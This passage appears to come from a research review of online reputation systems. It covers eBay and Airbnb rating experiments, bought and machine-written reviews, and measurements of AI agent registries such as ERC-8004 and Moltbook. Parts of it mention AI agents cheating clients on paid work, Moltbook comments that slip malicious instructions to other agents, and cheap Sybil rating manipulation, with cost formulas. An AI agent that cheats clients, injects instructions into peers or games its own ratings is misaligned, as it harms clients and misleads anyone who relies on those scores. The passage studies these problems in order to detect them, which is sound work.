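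Later data also suggest that buyers under-report problems. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), discussing research by Nosko and Tadelis, reports that buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of 44 million US transactions in October 2011 but opened formal disputes on 1%.

Biased ratings can still be useful if sellers differ enough. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay's administrative data and a survey. They estimate that buyers can correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. By the sample-size formula, 25 transactions are enough only when bad-signal rates are far apart, so the result probably depends on large differences between types of seller. It may not apply to AI agents whose harm rates differ by a few percentage points.

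### Sellers who leave

Bad feedback can drive sellers out of a market. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, by Cabral and Hortaçsu, follows eBay sellers over time. Their sales grew by 5% a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. If these rates lasted ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would fall to 43 instead of growing to 163.

Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales than the first, but they arrived 25% faster. Cabral and Hortaçsu think sellers probably took less care once their record was damaged, as the economic theory of deterrence would predict. Another possible explanation is that buyers became more willing to complain once someone else had, but they think this is less likely because second complaints were no harsher in tone than first ones.

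Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave, and they received more negative feedback just before leaving than their career average. They may have stopped trying because they planned to leave, or left because business was going badly, and the order of events doesn't show which. A seller's last rating also doesn't show whether the person behind the account went out of business or returned under a new name, as the theory of whitewashing predicts.

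When sellers leave after complaints, the remaining records overstate the quality of those who stay. Suppose a market has 50 good sellers who get complaints on 1% of sales and 50 bad ones who get them on 5%, and every seller leaves after their first complaint. After 50 sales each, about 30 good sellers and four bad ones remain. The market has improved because most bad sellers have left. But the remaining sellers all have perfect records, even though they will get complaints on about 1.5% of future sales. A researcher who sees only current accounts would overestimate these sellers' quality and miss the roughly 20 good sellers who left because of bad luck.

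### Bought and machine-written reviews

Sellers can also pay for good reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied large private groups, mostly on Facebook, where Amazon sellers recruit people to buy their products and review them favourably. Student assistants joined the groups and recorded which products sellers were promoting and when. The researchers then compared these dates with the products' ratings, sales ranks, prices and advertising on Amazon.

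Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. Sellers might buy reviews when they expect sales to rise anyway, so comparing sales before and after the purchase could be misleading. To avoid this problem, He and colleagues used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy, and found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

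A rule that only customers may leave reviews doesn't stop this, because the reviewers really buy the product. An agent registry that accepted feedback only with proof of payment would have the same weakness, since a principal could refund the payment privately.

Estimates of the practice's prevalence are much less certain. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work* estimates that up to 4.5 million sellers obtained reviews through these groups in a year. Private groups are hard to count completely, and an offer in a group doesn't show how many reviews it produced.

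Language models now make it easy to write convincing fake reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) compared real Amazon reviews with machine-written ones and found that neither people nor language models could tell them apart. Researchers therefore can't rely on the text alone to estimate how common machine-written reviews are.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for indirect evidence in 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on the business review site Trustpilot. They identified ten dates on which OpenAI released new models or cut prices. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake. If better models lead to more fakes, unverified reviews should change more than verified ones just after these dates.

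In the week after a new AI model was released, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The changes were modest, and they were largest for businesses with very few or very many reviews. Price cuts were not followed by similar changes. New models also led to short bursts of reviews. Lerman and colleagues think companies were mainly using AI to attack competitors.

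Another explanation is that better models helped genuinely dissatisfied customers write complaints, in which case AI would have raised the detection rate instead of the false-complaint rate. Unverified reviews include real experiences, and the study measures changes in ratings rather than who wrote the text.

Trustpilot's filtering makes the results harder to interpret. The site removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and the study includes only those that remain. Companies may have posted just as much machine-written praise for themselves, but Trustpilot may have been better at catching it. Lerman and colleagues therefore can't estimate the total share of machine-written reviews. Their data also end in December 2024, and much more capable models have come out since.

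## Field experiments on marketplace ratings

Sales records can't easily show what a reputation score is worth, because sellers with high scores often also have better goods, write clearer listings and answer questions faster. A field experiment avoids this problem by changing the score, or the way a site collects it, and keeping everything else the same.

### What an established record is worth

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with a vintage postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. The dealer opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. The established account sold one randomly chosen lot from each pair, and a new account sold the other. The two lots went on sale in different weeks at the same starting price, and buyers got the same service from every account.

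The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. After allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the true premium could be close to zero or more than twice the estimate.

The public score may not explain the whole premium. People who had already rated the dealer made up 24% of bidders on the established account's lots and 11% on the new accounts' lots, counting each bidder once per lot. These bidders may have trusted their own experience with the dealer more than the score.

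A seller who cheats and restarts with a new account loses the $1.23 premium on every sale until the new account catches up, so even a premium this small could deter cheating. If cheating saves the seller $10 worth of postcards, the lost premiums exceed that gain after nine sales. The new accounts had collected up to 17 positive ratings by the end, and the price gap had not measurably narrowed. This fits the theory that newcomers have to accept lower prices until they build a reputation, although Resnick and colleagues had no data on how much a seller could earn by cheating.

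The researchers also tested whether negative ratings hurt a new seller. They bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each, then had the dealer sell 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with complaints sold 40% of their lots and the others sold 46%. With so few lots, only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

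Buyers had good reason to care about a seller's past complaints. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier neutral or negative rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the complaints, because the listing showed only positive ratings minus negative ones and buyers had to click through to see more. An AI agent could easily read a seller's whole record, so poor display may matter less when the client is software.

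### Counting silent buyers

eBay later displayed the percentage of positive ratings too, but this hardly separates sellers. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 743,000 eBay users with at least one rating and found that 67% had a perfect percentage.

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, propose a measure called effective percent positive, which divides positive ratings by all sales, including those that received no rating. Suppose two sellers each have 98 positive ratings and two negative ones, from 125 and 200 sales respectively. Both have a public percentage of 98%, but their effective percentages are 78% and 49%. Across eBay, effective percent positive averaged about two thirds and differed among sellers whose public percentages were nearly identical.

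Dellarocas and Wood estimate that in eBay coin auctions, 18% of satisfied buyers stay silent and only about 4% of dissatisfied buyers complain. Suppose 5% of one seller's buyers are dissatisfied and 15% of another's. At those rates, telling the sellers apart by complaints alone, with 5% error rates, takes about 2,500 sales from each. Counting every sale without a positive rating as bad reduces that to about 310. This method wrongly counts 18% of satisfied buyers as dissatisfied, up from none, but it needs fewer sales because it detects nearly all dissatisfied buyers instead of 4%.

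The comparison is fair only if both sellers' customers are equally likely to leave feedback. If 28% of the better seller's satisfied buyers leave no feedback, instead of 18%, that seller's effective percentage will be lower than the worse seller's.

Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure in a randomised experiment on eBay. For some buyers, eBay used it to rank better sellers higher in search results, without showing them the measure. These buyers were more likely than the control group to buy on eBay again. This matters to the platform because a buyer who has a bad experience with one seller may leave the site, and then the other sellers lose business too.

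The experiment also avoided a likely problem with publishing the measure. Sellers who knew that silence counted against them could pester or pay silent buyers for praise, which would make silence less informative.

### Making it safer to complain

Other experiments tried to get more honest ratings by preventing retaliation. In about 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007, Bolton and colleagues found that sellers left feedback 87% of the time when the buyer had already done so and 51% of the time when the buyer had not. When both sides left bad ratings, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases.

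Bolton and colleagues considered two remedies. A blind system hides each rating until both sides have rated or the deadline has passed. A one-sided system lets buyers leave a rating that sellers can't answer. They tested both in a laboratory, where 192 students traded for 60 rounds. In each trade, three buyers bid for an item, the winner paid, and the seller then chose its quality, from 0% to 100%. Every student both bought and sold, so buyers also had a score to protect.

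Some students used an open system like eBay's, in which each side could see the other's rating and respond to it. Others used the blind system, and the rest used the open system with an extra one-sided rating of quality.

| System | Buyers who left feedback | Sellers who left feedback | Share of possible gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | 60% | 47% |
| Blind | 68% | 34% | about 55% |
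| Open, plus one-sided rating | 77% | 57% | about 60% |

Only the one-sided rating significantly increased the gains from trade in statistical tests, and each system had just eight independent groups of students. But both alternatives to the open system made scores more informative. A seller with ten more positive ratings than negative ones had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the open system, compared with 80% under either alternative. The difference came mainly from ratings of mediocre sales, because buyers complained about terrible ones in all three systems.

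eBay introduced one-sided ratings in the spring of 2007. Buyers could now also rate sellers from one to five on four points, such as the accuracy of the description, and sellers saw only averages. Among buyers who gave the lowest average in these ratings, about 15% still gave the seller a positive public rating. Hiding their criticism protected them. Sellers retaliated against 47% of buyers who combined the lowest average with a negative public rating, but only 0.4% of those who combined it with a positive one.

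Buyers also seem to have used the new information. Sellers with relatively good detailed ratings sold a larger share of their listings than before, and sellers with relatively bad ones sold a smaller share. Bolton and colleagues report that this effect is statistically significant, but eBay asked them to keep the underlying data confidential. There was no control group, so other changes on the site could have contributed. The economist Maryam Saeedi later found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after eBay also stopped sellers from retaliating against buyers who left negative feedback.

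### Revealing both reviews at once

Airbnb tested a blind review system. According to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, the site had previously published each review immediately. Under the new rule, it published both reviews once the guest and the host had each submitted one, or two weeks after checkout. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) compares randomly chosen listings under the new rule with others under the old one, for stays that ended between 10 May and 12 June 2014.

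The share of guests' ratings that were five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of their written reviews that a computer model classified as negative rose from 13% to 14%. These effects are clearly different from zero but small. Holtz and Fradkin report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests' average rating fell by only 0.25%.

The model's mistakes may cause it to understate the change in the written reviews. Fradkin and colleagues trained it on reviews with very good and very bad ratings. On similar reviews not used in training, it correctly flagged 81% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the good ones. If these rates also held for ordinary reviews, an increase of one percentage point in flagged reviews would mean an increase of about 1.4 points in negative ones.

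Unlike in the laboratory experiment, the blind system on Airbnb increased the number of reviews. Fradkin and colleagues attribute this to curiosity about the other side's review or a desire to make it public. After one side submitted a review, guests were 39% more likely and hosts 74% more likely to respond within a day than under the old rule. The students in the laboratory had less reason to respond, because they paid a small fee for each rating and couldn't tell whether the other side had left one to reveal.

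The more honest reviews didn't noticeably improve the market. Fradkin and colleagues find no reduction in adverse selection, meaning that bookings did not shift from bad listings to good ones. Guests under the new rule had booked about 1% fewer nights on Airbnb by the start of 2015, though this difference may be due to chance.

Bolton and colleagues also studied RentACoder, a site where clients hire programmers, which switched from open to blind ratings in 2005. Across 192,392 jobs, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but average ratings did not change significantly. There was no control group here either, but the result suggests that fear of retaliation was not the main reason for high ratings. That fits the evidence from another freelance site, where many employers were lenient because they didn't want to harm the freelancer.

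### Paying for more reviews

Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, study an experiment in which Airbnb tried to fill gaps in its records by offering randomly chosen guests a $25 coupon to review a listing that had no reviews. The offer raised the review rate by 53%, and the additional reviews were more negative on average, which suggests that some bad experiences had gone unreviewed.

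Fradkin and Holtz find that reviews prompted by a coupon did not change the number of nights hosts sold or improve the measured quality of later stays. This may be partly because Airbnb rounded average ratings to half stars and showed them only after three ratings, so an extra critical rating often left the displayed score unchanged. A new listing that attracts guests will also soon get a review without a coupon.

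The Airbnb results may differ from those of the eBay search experiment because eBay changed which sellers buyers saw first, while Airbnb collected slightly better reviews and left guests to find and use them. This explanation is only a guess, since the two sites also differ in many other ways. An experiment could test it by using the additional Airbnb reviews to rank listings for some guests but not others.

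### Changing the words on the scale

A site can also word its rating options so that the top grade is harder to give. Garg and Johari (2021), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, study a randomised experiment on an online labour market. The site added a question to its feedback form and varied the wording and possible answers. Some employers rated the freelancer on a numerical scale, while others chose from descriptions, such as how the freelancer compared with others they had hired. The scales with specific descriptions and several grades of praise produced far fewer top ratings and distinguished better between good and average freelancers.

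Asking clients whether a freelancer is one of the best they have hired can separate good freelancers from average ones with fewer ratings than asking for stars. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of a good freelancer's clients and 80% of an average one's would give five stars. Telling the two apart with 5% error rates would take about 130 ratings each. If 40% of the good freelancer's clients and 15% of the average one's would say "one of the best", it would take about 30 each, because the gap between the percentages is wider.

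The experiment added a question without replacing the public rating, so it does not show how employers would answer if hiring depended on the new scale. Private scores on another labour market began to inflate once the site published their averages, and descriptive answers might inflate too. Clear descriptions could slow the inflation, because an employer would have to make a specific false statement to help an average freelancer.

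### Which repairs would help with AI agents

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so any lesson for agents is an inference. Preventing retaliation probably still matters when the same companies both hire agents and offer their own. About 65% of eBay traders in Bolton and colleagues' data had both bought and sold, which is why a bad rating could hurt a buyer. A platform can easily keep ratings secret until both sides have submitted one. On a public blockchain, where anyone can read a rating as soon as it arrives, both sides would have to post encrypted ratings first and publish the keys later.

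The increase in reviews at Airbnb is less likely to carry over to AI agents, because it seems to depend on human curiosity. But a platform can require a client's software to file a report before it closes a job, which would solve the problem of silent clients unless the software submits five stars every time. If reports stay optional, a platform should be careful about treating silence as a bad sign. A missing rating may mean that a person was disappointed, but with an agent it may only mean that the developer never programmed it to leave ratings.

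Worded scales could be more specific for AI agents than for people. A platform could ask whether the tests passed, whether the work arrived on time and whether the agent changed any files outside the task, rather than how good the agent was. Such questions leave less room for politeness, and the platform could check some of the answers against its own logs.

Using a better score in search rankings also seems likely to carry over to AI agents, since clients don't have to notice or understand the score. The platform would still have to reserve some jobs for newcomers.

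However, these repairs only improve how clients report what they noticed, without helping them notice more. In the earlier example based on the cheating benchmark, clients who miss most of the cheating must file about 7,300 reports on each agent to tell the two agents apart. If half of clients report, regardless of how the job went, this takes about 14,600 jobs, and getting every client to report would halve that number. If experts who catch all the cheating check the work instead, about 420 jobs are enough, even with the same rate of false complaints. A platform with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more by having experts check a few hundred random jobs than by persuading every client to leave a rating.

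## Measurements of deployed agent registries and platforms

AI agents have had their own public reputation records since early 2026. The best-studied ones use the ERC-8004 standard, which runs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Because these records are public, researchers can examine every registration and rating without depending on a platform to release its data.

### How ERC-8004 and x402 work

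ERC-8004 defines three registries. In the identity registry, each agent is a token that its owner can sell or give away. The token can point to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry stores ratings. Each rating is a number with up to two free-text tags for what it measures, such as "uptime", and it can link to a file with more evidence. The validation registry is for independent checks. For example, a validator might put up a deposit and rerun the agent's work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working validation registry on the three blockchains they studied, so clients there have only the ratings.

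Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has authorised. A rater doesn't have to register, prove that they hired the agent, or pay anything beyond the blockchain's transaction fee. Raters can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible, and anyone can reply to it.

Earlier drafts had stricter rules. The first, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required raters to register and had each agent authorise a client's feedback when it accepted a job. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, no longer required raters to register but kept the signed permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version does not require permission or limit scores to that range.

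Requiring permission would have made it harder for strangers to attack an agent's score. But an agent could have refused permission to clients who seemed likely to complain, which would have lowered the detection rate. A principal could also have authorised its own fake clients, and the later Ethereum draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks would still be possible.

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for web services. An agent requests something from a server, and the server replies with a price and the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A third party called a facilitator checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Payments matter for reputation because they could show that a rater was really a customer. ERC-8004 lets raters attach proof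 of payment but neither requires nor checks it.

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey later extended to 1 September 2026, counted 432,913 payments totalling $130,171 through one x402 contract on the blockchain Base. The median payment was $0.0012. About $104,000 of the total moved on one day in December 2025, when wallets passed much of the same money along to one another. Monthly payments peaked at about 240,000 in March 2026 and fell to 1,098 in August. These counts and totals are lower bounds for x402 as a whole, because payments can also take other routes.

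### Who registers and who rates

Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the launch of ERC-8004 to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
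| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no registration file, and nearly half of all agents came from transactions that registered several at once. On BSC, most agents have a valid file, but about half of them share the same description of a trading agent, and few declare a service.

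The share of working agents could be lower than the table suggests, because declaring a service doesn't prove that it works. It could also be higher, because a file counts as valid only if one field matches the official identifier exactly, and a quarter of agents on Base have a file that fails this check.

Many rated agents are also placeholders. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents (41%) have no registration file. A client would struggle to find such an agent through the registry, let alone hire it, so it is unclear what these ratings are based on.

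Even if every rating were honest, there would be too few to estimate agents' bad-signal rates precisely. An agent with a 30% bad-signal rate has a 24% chance of a perfect record after four ratings. The most-rated agent in the data has 1,552 ratings, barely enough to distinguish a 5% rate from a 7% rate.

The registries have grown quickly since May, but the growth has not fixed this problem. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. On BSC, registrations had more than tripled to 324,450, while ratings had hardly changed, at 29,626. On Base, ratings had grown to roughly 460,000, or almost six per registered agent. Across all the blockchains, only 21,872 addresses had submitted the 505,567 ratings, and one address had submitted every rating on the Gnosis blockchain.

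Shen and colleagues also found two patterns of mass registration. On BSC, 264,877 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each. These addresses might belong to people collecting wallets in the hope of a reward. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on registrations per address would stop the second pattern but not the first.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely rate one another. However, software can also control an ordinary wallet, so this doesn't show that people wrote the ratings.

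### Four tests of the average rating

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a client to be able to trust the average of an agent's ratings, and find that the average meets none of them. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few raters must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it gains.

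This tests the simplest possible score. ERC-8004's designers expect clients to choose which raters and tags to count, and other companies to build better scores from the data. But a better formula can't fully make up for ratings that nobody can connect to real work.

Ratings are hard to compare because raters can submit almost any number and no rule defines what a tag means. On Base, one common tag records revenue, with values from 50 to 4,971, while another records a simple endorsement as 1. An agent with one rating of 90 out of 100 and one endorsement recorded as 1 would have an average of 45.5. Averaging only ratings with the same tag helps but doesn't solve the problem. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, so some raters apparently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

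**Robustness.** A single rating can move an average anywhere if its value is extreme enough. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can change the average to τ by submitting one rating of:

(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

The most-rated agent has an average of 99.9 over 1,552 ratings. A single rating of about −155,000, which the registry would accept, would bring the average down to zero.

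Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still add perfect ratings. An agent with *n* ratings that average *m* needs *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up, to raise its average to τ. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two perfect ratings to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to tags that seem to use a hundred-point scale. The median agent on each blockchain could reach 90 with one perfect rating, and between 68% and 88% of agents could do it with five or fewer.

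**Real interactions.** On Ethereum, 98.7% of ratings have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, compared with 100.0% on BSC and 99.3% on Base. Raters might have been customers who didn't attach evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each rater on Base had ever made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% of raters had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

The other 94% of raters may have paid from another wallet or in another way, or used a free service, so their ratings weren't necessarily invented. Some common tags, such as "reachable", record whether an agent responds, which a monitoring program can check without buying anything. Such a rating can be accurate, but it is little evidence of whether the agent cheats its clients.

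**Cost of manipulation.** The median transaction fee for a rating is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needs one perfect rating to reach a score of 90, so these fees are also the median costs of reaching that score. Xiong and colleagues could trace x402 payments to some agents on Base. The median agent in this group had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of the manipulation.

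An attacker wouldn't gain all of an agent's revenue by raising its score, so the ratio of 259 overstates the profit. But at these prices, the manipulation is profitable if it brings in even a third of a cent.

The same fee may be too high for honest raters. The median x402 payment in Shen and colleagues' data is $0.0012, so a client on Base would typically pay more than twice as much to rate a job as to buy it. An ordinary customer has almost no reason to pay that fee, unlike a principal who wants a better score.

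### Raters with a shared funder

Owners can easily evade the rule against rating their own agents by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for groups of raters that one party might control. A new wallet usually can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it the blockchain's own currency. The researchers traced each rater's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged raters whose trails led back to the same wallet, including trails across different blockchains.

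| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Agents with both flagged and other ratings | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on these agents' scores | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

The last row is the original score minus the score without flagged ratings. Flagged ratings therefore raised scores on Ethereum, lowered them on BSC and made little difference to the median agent on Base.

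A shared funder is weak evidence that two wallets belong to the same principal. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders but don't mention excluding exchange wallets. Platforms that set up wallets for their users could cause the same problem. The platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred almost all of them to separate addresses. If it also paid those users' first fees, they would all look like one principal.

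The flagged share therefore doesn't measure how many raters are fake. Suppose half of raters are fake and the method flags all of them, along with 80% of the honest ones because they used the same few exchanges. It would then flag 90% of raters, about what it flags on Base. To estimate how often the method wrongly flags wallets, researchers could apply it to a control group, a random sample of wallets that have never rated an agent, and see how many share a funder.

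The payment records are another reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings have proof of payment attached, and the method flags 713 of them. Of the 770, 668 cite payments that really reached an escrow account, which holds a client's money until the work is done, so at least 611 flagged ratings must cite real payments. Some of these raters may have copied someone else's payment details or paid their own agents, but others may be real customers whom the method wrongly flagged. Xiong and colleagues instead treat the flags as evidence that proofs of payment are worthless, since any rater can enter false data.

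The pattern on Ethereum is also ambiguous. Flagged raters wrote 61% of the ratings for agents with a valid file and a service, but only 10% of the ratings for agents with no file. Xiong and colleagues suggest attackers focus on the agents clients are most likely to choose. However, the flagged raters could also be real customers, who would mostly rate working agents and would raise those agents' scores if satisfied.

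The raters' behavior is more convincing evidence. On BSC, one funder is linked to 20 raters who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Of their ratings, 73% were a score of 70, and they submitted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a perfect 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions.

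Independent customers would be unlikely to behave like this. Besides flagging innocent raters, the method can miss coordinated ones. It missed the Base group because it ignores smart contracts as funders, and Xiong and colleagues found the group only by tracing the contract's transactions separately.

Coordinated ratings may be honest. The BSC group could be an automated testing service that runs 20 wallets. Its many scores of 70 probably explain why flagged ratings lowered the averages on BSC. Many tags on Base concern risk, which would also fit a service that scores every agent in the registry. A client should still count such a service as one rater rather than twenty, and needs information about how it scores agents.

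A comparison between blockchains also suggests that the ratings contain little information about quality. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, and the correlation between their scores on the two chains is only 0.05. It should be higher if the ratings measured how good an agent is. The low correlation may be partly because nearly all of these agents score between 90 and 100 on BSC, so their scores there differ little.

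### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team and make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

1. Define a test for whether an agent is active, and hide inactive agents from searches.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for overall ratings.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, and limit how much one rater can contribute.
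4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least show how many ratings do.
5. Make it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it, for example with deposits that dishonest raters lose.
6. Group raters by funder or verified identity, and limit the influence of each group.

Fixing the units and ranges seems the easiest change and would prevent the most absurd averages. A median is harder to manipulate than an average because an attacker needs about half of the ratings to control it, but this offers little protection when an agent has few ratings. If an agent has four honest ratings, close to the average on Base, an attacker can outvote them with five fake ones for about 1.4 cents.

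Requiring verified payments would leave almost no ratings at first. Even if each of the 770 ratings on Base with proof of payment were genuine and about a different agent, fewer than 3% of rated agents would have one. Principals could still pay their own agents to create evidence.

Deposits would make fake ratings more expensive, but someone would have to decide which ratings are dishonest. Clients who report harm that is hard to prove might lose their deposits, so many would not report it, which would lower the detection rate.

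Limiting each funder's influence would give the 20 raters on BSC the combined influence of one rater, without requiring proof that they cheated. However, it would do the same to all customers of an exchange unless the registry could recognise exchange wallets. Verified identities would avoid this problem but would reduce privacy and access, as binding scores to principals does.

Developers have mostly proposed additions to ERC-8004 rather than changes to its core. In the standard's public discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, which runs to June 2026, one team describes AgentBond, a system in which agents deposit their own money before accepting work. If the client disputes the result, three reviewers compare the request with what the agent delivered, and a majority can award the client the agent's deposit. Another team's system lets anyone challenge a result within 24 hours, and whoever loses the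 dispute forfeits a deposit. Both systems ran on test networks when the teams described them.

A further proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would link an agent's registrations on different blockchains. Penalties would follow the agent's main identity even if its owner removed the link to the blockchain where the misconduct happened. This would make it harder to escape a bad record by moving to another blockchain, though an owner might still start again with a new main identity.

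In September 2026, Shen and colleagues still described registration and rating as cheap and open to anyone. They argue that the standard has solved how to give agents addresses, but that identities and ratings still need to be made costly enough to be meaningful.

### Popularity and quality on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents vote on one another's posts and comments and collect reputation points called karma. By Reid and colleagues' figures, Moltbook has almost ninety agents per known principal, so ninety upvotes could represent one person's preference.

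The ERC-8004 registries have about 1.7 registrations per address, which makes them look much less concentrated than Moltbook. But one person or organization can control several addresses, and Moltbook's higher ratio may only mean that researchers could identify who controlled the accounts there.

In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) tested whether popular agents on Moltbook write better comments. They had a language model use written criteria to rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. The average rating was above 0.65 out of 1 for 73% of the agents and below 0.35 for about 10%.

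These ratings were almost unrelated to popularity. Their correlation was 0.03 with upvotes and 0.02 with karma. Median karma was 117 for agents with low ratings and 116 for those with high ratings. At a correlation of 0.03, the agent with more upvotes in a random pair would also have the higher rating only about 51% of the time.

Three comments are a small sample, but noise alone probably doesn't explain the result. Even if only a quarter of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences between agents, correcting for this would raise the correlation with upvotes to just 0.06. A second language model rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings correlated with the first model's at 0.85. However, the two models could share biases, and no human ratings are available to check them against.

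The study also provides little evidence about harmful behaviour. Most low-rated agents seemed to mean well but reasoned poorly, made little effort or promoted themselves. The language model flagged only 18 attempts to slip malicious instructions to other agents, out of 14,966 comments. These data give no reason to think that upvotes predict which agents cheat on paid work, although they might. The sample also leaves out less active agents, for which the relationship could differ.

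### A registry that allows for thin evidence

The Moltbook ratings came from a trial of Cairn, a reputation system that Chard and colleagues built for agents, tools and data sources. An agent can look up a tool before using it and submit a rating afterwards. An add-on for the coding agent Claude Code does this automatically, using a small language model to rate each use of a tool. This avoids the problem of clients that don't submit ratings, but the ratings omit any harm the model fails to detect.

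Cairn uses a version of the Beta score that moves closer to 0.5 when there is little evidence. If *n* is the total weight of the evidence and μ is the Beta score, Cairn's score is:

[*n*/(*n* + 3)]μ + [3/(*n* + 3)] × 0.5

Cairn gives an agent with four recent perfect ratings a score of 0.69, while a plain average on an ERC-8004 registry would give it 100 out of 100. Cairn also reports *n*/(*n* + 3) as a confidence measure, so clients can tell an agent with mixed ratings from one with hardly any.

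Cairn also halves a rating's weight every three days. An agent that gets one perfect rating a day never has more than the equivalent of about five new ratings, so its score never rises above 0.72. This rapid decay is better suited to detecting tools that suddenly break than to distinguishing agents whose harm rates differ only slightly.

In simulations by Chard and colleagues, Cairn worked well as long as most raters were honest. When dishonest agents gave every peer a score of zero, Cairn wrongly flagged almost no honest agents until the attackers approached half of the population. It then began to flag nearly all the honest agents. An attacker could easily reach that share on an open registry, where new raters cost less than a cent each.

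How clients used the scores mattered just as much. The simulations used F1 to measure how well a system detected agents that always gave wrong answers. F1 is 1 if the system flags every bad agent and no good ones. It was 1.00 when clients chose agents at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the scores. But it fell to 0.07 when clients refused to use any agent below a fixed score and confidence level, because the bad agents then got too little work to generate evidence against them.

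Clients may not find ratings that exist. Cairn lets an agent describe a task and search past ratings for suitable tools. Chard and colleagues tested this on 933 real ratings of 218 tools and data sources. The tool that a rater had used appeared in the top five results 72% of the time for most tools, but only 34% of the time for tools with mostly negative ratings. A tool missing from the results may have a bad record rather than none, so an agent should look it up by name before using it.

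## Experiments in which language-model agents are rated

In a simulated market, researchers know which sellers lied, so they can check ratings against what the agents did, which is usually impossible with public registries. They can also change the score while keeping everything else the same. Several experiments from 2026 simulate such markets with language models as the sellers, and sometimes as the buyers too.

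### Sellers that invent product features

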